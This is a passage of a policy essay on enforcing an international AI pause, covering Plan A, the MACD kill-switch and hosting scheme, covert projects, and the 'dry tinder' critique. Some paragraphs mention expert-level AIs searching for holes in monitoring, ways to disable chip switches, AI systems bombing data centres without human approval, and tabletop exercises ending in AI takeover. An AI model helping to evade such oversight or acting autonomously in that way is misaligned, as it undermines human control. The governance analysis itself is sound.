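Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the US and China to attract nearly every other state and to suppress AI projects in the rest. They estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint pause without wider enforcement would probably provide a couple of years' delay. Much of the enforcement is therefore aimed at third countries, where it might well work. A mid-sized state with a secret data centre would have both superpowers against it and nowhere to buy chips. That should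 put q, the chance of a shutdown in time, near the top of the earlier range for weak states, or above it.

The treaty does much less about a covert project in the United States or China. The suspect would hold half the seats on the council, so the accuser would have to rely on the leverage it already has today from chips, minerals and missiles. The accuser could at least cite a clear rule, and other states might join an embargo more readily if they had signed the treaty too.

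The research ban could slow a covert project by giving it less to copy. But the ban is vague, and Schelling thought vague demands were hard to enforce. Inspectors would also depend on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking leaks of secrets through verification, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They also concede that governments don't have the will to sign it now.

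Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, also worries that a complete halt would help covert projects. Under Plan A, the parties can adjust the speed of declared projects to stay ahead of covert ones, although not by too much, because a covert project would probably steal many of their advances.

### How MACD would work

Plan A lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing while regulators hold back dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. MACD is a way to remove the extra chips.

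Kokotajlo describes two ways to create this leverage in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. The first is to design each new chip to run only while it keeps receiving a code from the rival country. If China stopped sending codes, the new American data centres would stop working, and vice versa. The second is for each country to build its new data centres within the other's reach, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's buildings, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips first.

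Kokotajlo would use both methods, because some politicians distrust anything a hacker might bypass, while others would never agree to build abroad. Neither method requires anyone to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia. He admits that MACD could still lead to a world war, but hopes it would give governments a way to avoid one.

Several events could trigger the penalty, such as an open race to superintelligence, an end to inspections, or a war over Taiwan. Each government decides alone whether to impose it. The other side would then lose all its new data centres, and the government that imposed the penalty should expect to lose its own in return.

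The host countries would also have a say. Kyle Corbitt, a software engineer quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target. In response, Kokotajlo suggests picking a more willing country. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might want a share of the data centres and the right to inspect them. It would also be able to destroy them, which would appeal to Mongolia but give the United States and China another government to worry about.

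### Why MACD can't switch off a covert site

A rival's switch works only on declared chips that were built with one. A covert project would use older or smuggled chips, or chips from a secret production line, and its owner would not locate it in Mongolia. MACD therefore can't stop a covert project directly, but it lets the rival threaten to destroy the owner's declared data centres unless the project stops.

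A large hostage can make a threat effective even if it is unlikely to be carried out. In the earlier example, the owner stopped only if it saw more than a 55 percent chance of punishment. If punishment costs it declared chips worth 2,000 instead of 200, any chance above 5.5 percent is enough, so a government that is 90 percent sure its rival would never act might still close the site.

The coalition's own losses from acting also grow. In the earlier example, it stood to lose 200 by acting, and it was ready to act once the project's chance of success passed 13 percent. If it would instead lose declared data centres worth 1,000, that chance has to pass 67 percent, and little time may be left by then.

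Kokotajlo wants destroying compute to do so much harm that governments would do it only to prevent something worse. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he expects them to deal with lesser dangers through tariffs, export controls and the other usual tools of diplomacy. A covert project with ten years of work left would probably count as a lesser danger, so if inspectors find it that early, MACD adds little to the leverage states already have.

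Carrying out the threat could even help the covert project. Suppose that in 2034 the United States has 35 percent of the world's 60 billion H100e, 42,000 times as many as a Chinese covert project with 500,000. After mutual destruction, each country would keep only its "cold storage", a reserve outside the rival's reach that is roughly as large as its stock before the deal. If that leaves the United States with 160 million H100e, its advantage over the covert project falls to 320 to one. China would also have no hostages left to protect, and so no reason to close the site.

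China's threat is less believable than the United States'. In Plan A, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States has 35 percent of world compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent, but the reserves in cold storage are split 80 to 8. Mutual destruction would leave China with a tenth of American capacity, down from more than half. The United States could improve its relative position by acting if it caught China cheating, whereas China would make its own position much worse by acting against the United States. An American president with a secret project would therefore have less to fear.

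MACD is better suited to stopping an exposed project from moving into its owner's declared data centres, where the switches would reach it. That keeps the project slow and gives the others more time to try other measures.

### Dry tinder and Tom Davidson's three challenges

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the growth in chips under Plan A to filling a city with wooden scaffolding after stopping a fire at its gates. By his reading of Plan A's figures, world compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A's modellers estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, the growth by 2033 would make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the ten-thousandfold growth by 2040 about 600 times faster.

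| If the deal collapses in | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 | About 14 hours |

The 2040 figure is sensitive to small changes in the growth assumed after 2034. Davidson uses the middle of a range, and the ends of that range give speed-ups of about 240 and 1,600, which correspond to a day and a half and five hours. Kokotajlo's own guess for 2033 is a month. The Cuban missile crisis is the only one of the historical cases that ended within a month.

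In Plan A, forbidden methods as well as chips could fuel a secret intelligence explosion. Companies publish their new methods even when regulators forbid anyone to use them, so a cheater could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies also acquire enough compute to attempt an explosion. Forethought argues that these conditions make the pause unstable, because a state that fears a rival's secret explosion is tempted to start its own first.

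How bad this is depends on what would have happened without a deal. If a race in 2030 would almost certainly have ended in disaster, a faster race in 2033 can't be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow and fairly safe, Plan A could cause the dangerous race it was meant to prevent.

Plan A proposes MACD, but Davidson doubts that it would work quickly enough. A violation has to be detected within hours or days. Otherwise the intelligence explosion may be over, or the cheat may have copied the weights and methods elsewhere before its data centres are disabled. The cheat could also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for holes in the monitoring. Davidson would train AIs everywhere to refuse such work. Kokotajlo would have research clusters publish their logs in real time, so that rival companies, foreign governments and the public could all look for violations.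 A monthly audit would leave a cheat a month between visits. Both proposals concern declared data centres. A covert site wouldn't publish logs, and its operators alone would decide how to train its AIs.

The other side must then destroy the chips just as fast. A government planning to cheat could secretly disable the switches and have troops ready to fly in and defend the buildings. Davidson suggests banning that government's forces from the host country. He sees no easy fix for a world with more than two leading powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could stop Europe on its own, and China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

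Davidson worries most about whether anyone would choose to act. Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back because it expects retaliation. By the same logic, the victim of cheating under MACD would have reason to leave the cheat's data centres alone, so as not to lose its own. Acting would also mean destroying chip factories and billions of robots, since a cheat that kept them could soon rebuild, and by then they would make up most of the economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which would cost it far less than such destruction.

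Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that if a new American president decided to go ahead with superintelligence because it now seemed safe, other governments might be too frightened of the economic damage to stop it. He argues that if they let it happen, they must have judged the danger modest, and that the world would still have gained several years to prepare. This is a fair defence of Plan A against having no plan, but a weaker defence of MACD, because governments might hold back even when they think the danger is grave, and Kokotajlo names bad judgement by regulators as his greatest concern.

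Davidson's possible remedy is to let reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would raise p, the chance of punishment, to nearly one, but every false alarm would cause an economic catastrophe. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is nearly 10 percent. A covert site would also rarely produce evidence that a machine could act on. For example, the proof might be one engineer's testimony, which people would have to weigh.

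### Holding back hardware instead

Davidson prefers an alternative in which the parties ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build more chips, which takes time.

Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable plan but prefers his own, because a government can't make people forget an algorithm the way it can destroy a chip. Extra chips also help with safety, because parties with plenty of them could run an AI that reasons in readable English, which might need ten times more compute than one that reasons in strings of numbers. He also suspects that new designs are more likely to go wrong than larger versions of old ones.

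Under the alternative, which freezes world compute, a covert project would benefit from every published or stolen software improvement, while the declared projects would gain no chips to stay ahead. If compute were frozen at 200 million H100e, a covert project with 500,000 would have 1/400 of the world's compute, compared with 1/120,000 by 2034 under Plan A. To counter this, Forethought suggests better security and methods that run well only on very large clusters or on special chips that a covert site couldn't get.

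Davidson's best argument is that limiting chips first is easier to reverse. Parties that do so can build more later if they find that MACD works and covert projects are rare, while parties that build first would have to destroy valuable property to change course. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but this is a good reason to be slow to build. The argument is weaker if someone has already hidden a lot of chips, since the covert project would be catching up during the wait.

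### Disputes short of destruction

Most accusations wouldn't justify wrecking two economies, and Plan A has no agreed way to settle them. A critic of the AI Futures Project made this objection shortly after the scenario came out, asking whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." In his example, a passage set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to learn on the job. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The President calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too.

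He thinks agreements exist to narrow what the parties fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable without knowing how they would settle a dispute. He also suspects the gap is no accident, because if only the United States and China have votes, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

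Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen well. He offered to adopt any better procedure someone proposed, and said that transparency plus MACD would be better than the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case.

The critic answered that the missing rules could stop governments from signing the deal, since they would be accepting a definite danger in place of a vague one. China might trigger MACD because its economy relied less on AI chips than America's did, or an unstable American president might trigger it for no good reason. Under nuclear deterrence, both sides can use radar to check whether missiles are in the air, but warnings about AI would come from experts who disagree with each other.

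The objection is even stronger for covert projects, because chips could go missing without a government hiding them. Kokotajlo says that because of smuggling, China may not know where all its chips are, and so couldn't prove its innocence if the United States accused it of hiding them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recommends that every major power keep track of its own chips, much as Americans want Russia to know where its nuclear material is.

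The parties could agree on a procedure for this case more easily than for disputes about research, because the facts are simpler. For example, the accused state might have two weeks to open a named building to inspectors. If it refused, the accuser could stop sending codes to 1 percent of the accused state's new chips, then 2 percent, and resume when inspectors got in. The threat of a small penalty like this is much easier to believe than a threat of total destruction. The penalty would also last only as long as the refusal, which gives the accused state a reason to comply.

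But governments could also misuse a penalty that is easy to impose. Kokotajlo made MACD all-or-nothing partly so that no government would delete a rival's chips over a tariff. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, likes MACD for a related reason. In comments that thezvi quotes, he says that it lets a few powers stop everyone's compute but doesn't let them single out people they dislike while exempting themselves. A graded penalty would need rules about proof to prevent such abuse, and the parties would have to agree on who judges the proof.

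Buterin also suggests that people who disagree about AI could settle in advance which events would justify a slowdown. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because developers have already crossed many supposed red lines. An agreement about covert sites could fail in the same way, though a penalty that starts automatically would be harder to ignore.

### The designs compared

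The table assumes that the covert project belongs to the United States or China.

| | MAIM | MIRI's draft agreement | MACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bid for AI dominance | A training run over 10²⁴ FLOP, or forbidden research | Breakdown of the deal |
| Who decides | Any rival | A council of the United States and China | The United States or China, each alone |
| Penalty | Sabotage, then strikes | Export controls and sanctions, then destruction of AI infrastructure | Loss of new declared data centres |
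| Reach into a covert site | Yes, once rivals find it | Only by sabotage or attack | None |
| Credibility | Fair for secret sabotage, low for missiles | Low, since the suspect sits on the council | Low until the project is nearly finished |
| Speed | Days to years | Probably years, unless someone attacks | Minutes for declared chips |
| Risk of war | High if attacks become open | Low for sanctions, high for strikes | Moderate, if no troops defend the data centres |
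| Openness to abuse | High, as each rival judges for itself | Mostly a danger to smaller states | High, because either side can cripple the other's economy |
| Main objection | Rivals may misjudge what they see | It adds little leverage over its two leaders | Nobody may dare to use it |

The designs would work better together. MIRI's treaty has the clearest rule, MACD could stop a caught state from moving its project into declared data centres, and only sabotage or attack reaches the hidden site. None of them removes the difficulty of attacking a nuclear-armed state. If the covert project is in a third country, MIRI's design looks strongest, because the two governments that would normally block each other would be on the same side.

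### The odds of adoption and collapse

If something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening and then an even chance of lasting until 2040, as Plan A estimates, there is only a 2.5 to 10 percent chance that the world adopts such a deal and still has it in good order in 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even with Plan A in place, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

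If the risk of collapse were the same every year from 2029, an even chance of collapse by 2040 would mean a risk of about 6 percent a year, or about 22 percent by 2033. A collapse that early would be less dangerous than a later one, since the tinder would still be fairly low. The record of arms control is mixed. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. That treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years.

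The odds of adoption depend on which country thinks it is losing. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal once it sees that it can't catch up. The critic of the AI Futures Project is less sure that China will fall behind, and thinks China might decide that such an invasive deal is unnecessary. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken his case that China would sign, but said it would give the United States more reason to. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

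Kokotajlo's team has also run about a hundred exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Roughly ten began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. About two of the ten still ended in an AI takeover, after the players limited compute for years without learning much about safety and a new administration lifted the limits. Players also started covert projects that nobody had scripted. In about four of the hundred exercises, the world agreed to shut down most data centres and rebuild slowly, while the United States, China or both kept a small secret project running on smuggled chips. Each time, the session ended before anyone found out whether the others could stop it. People who enjoy such games may also take risks that real leaders wouldn't.
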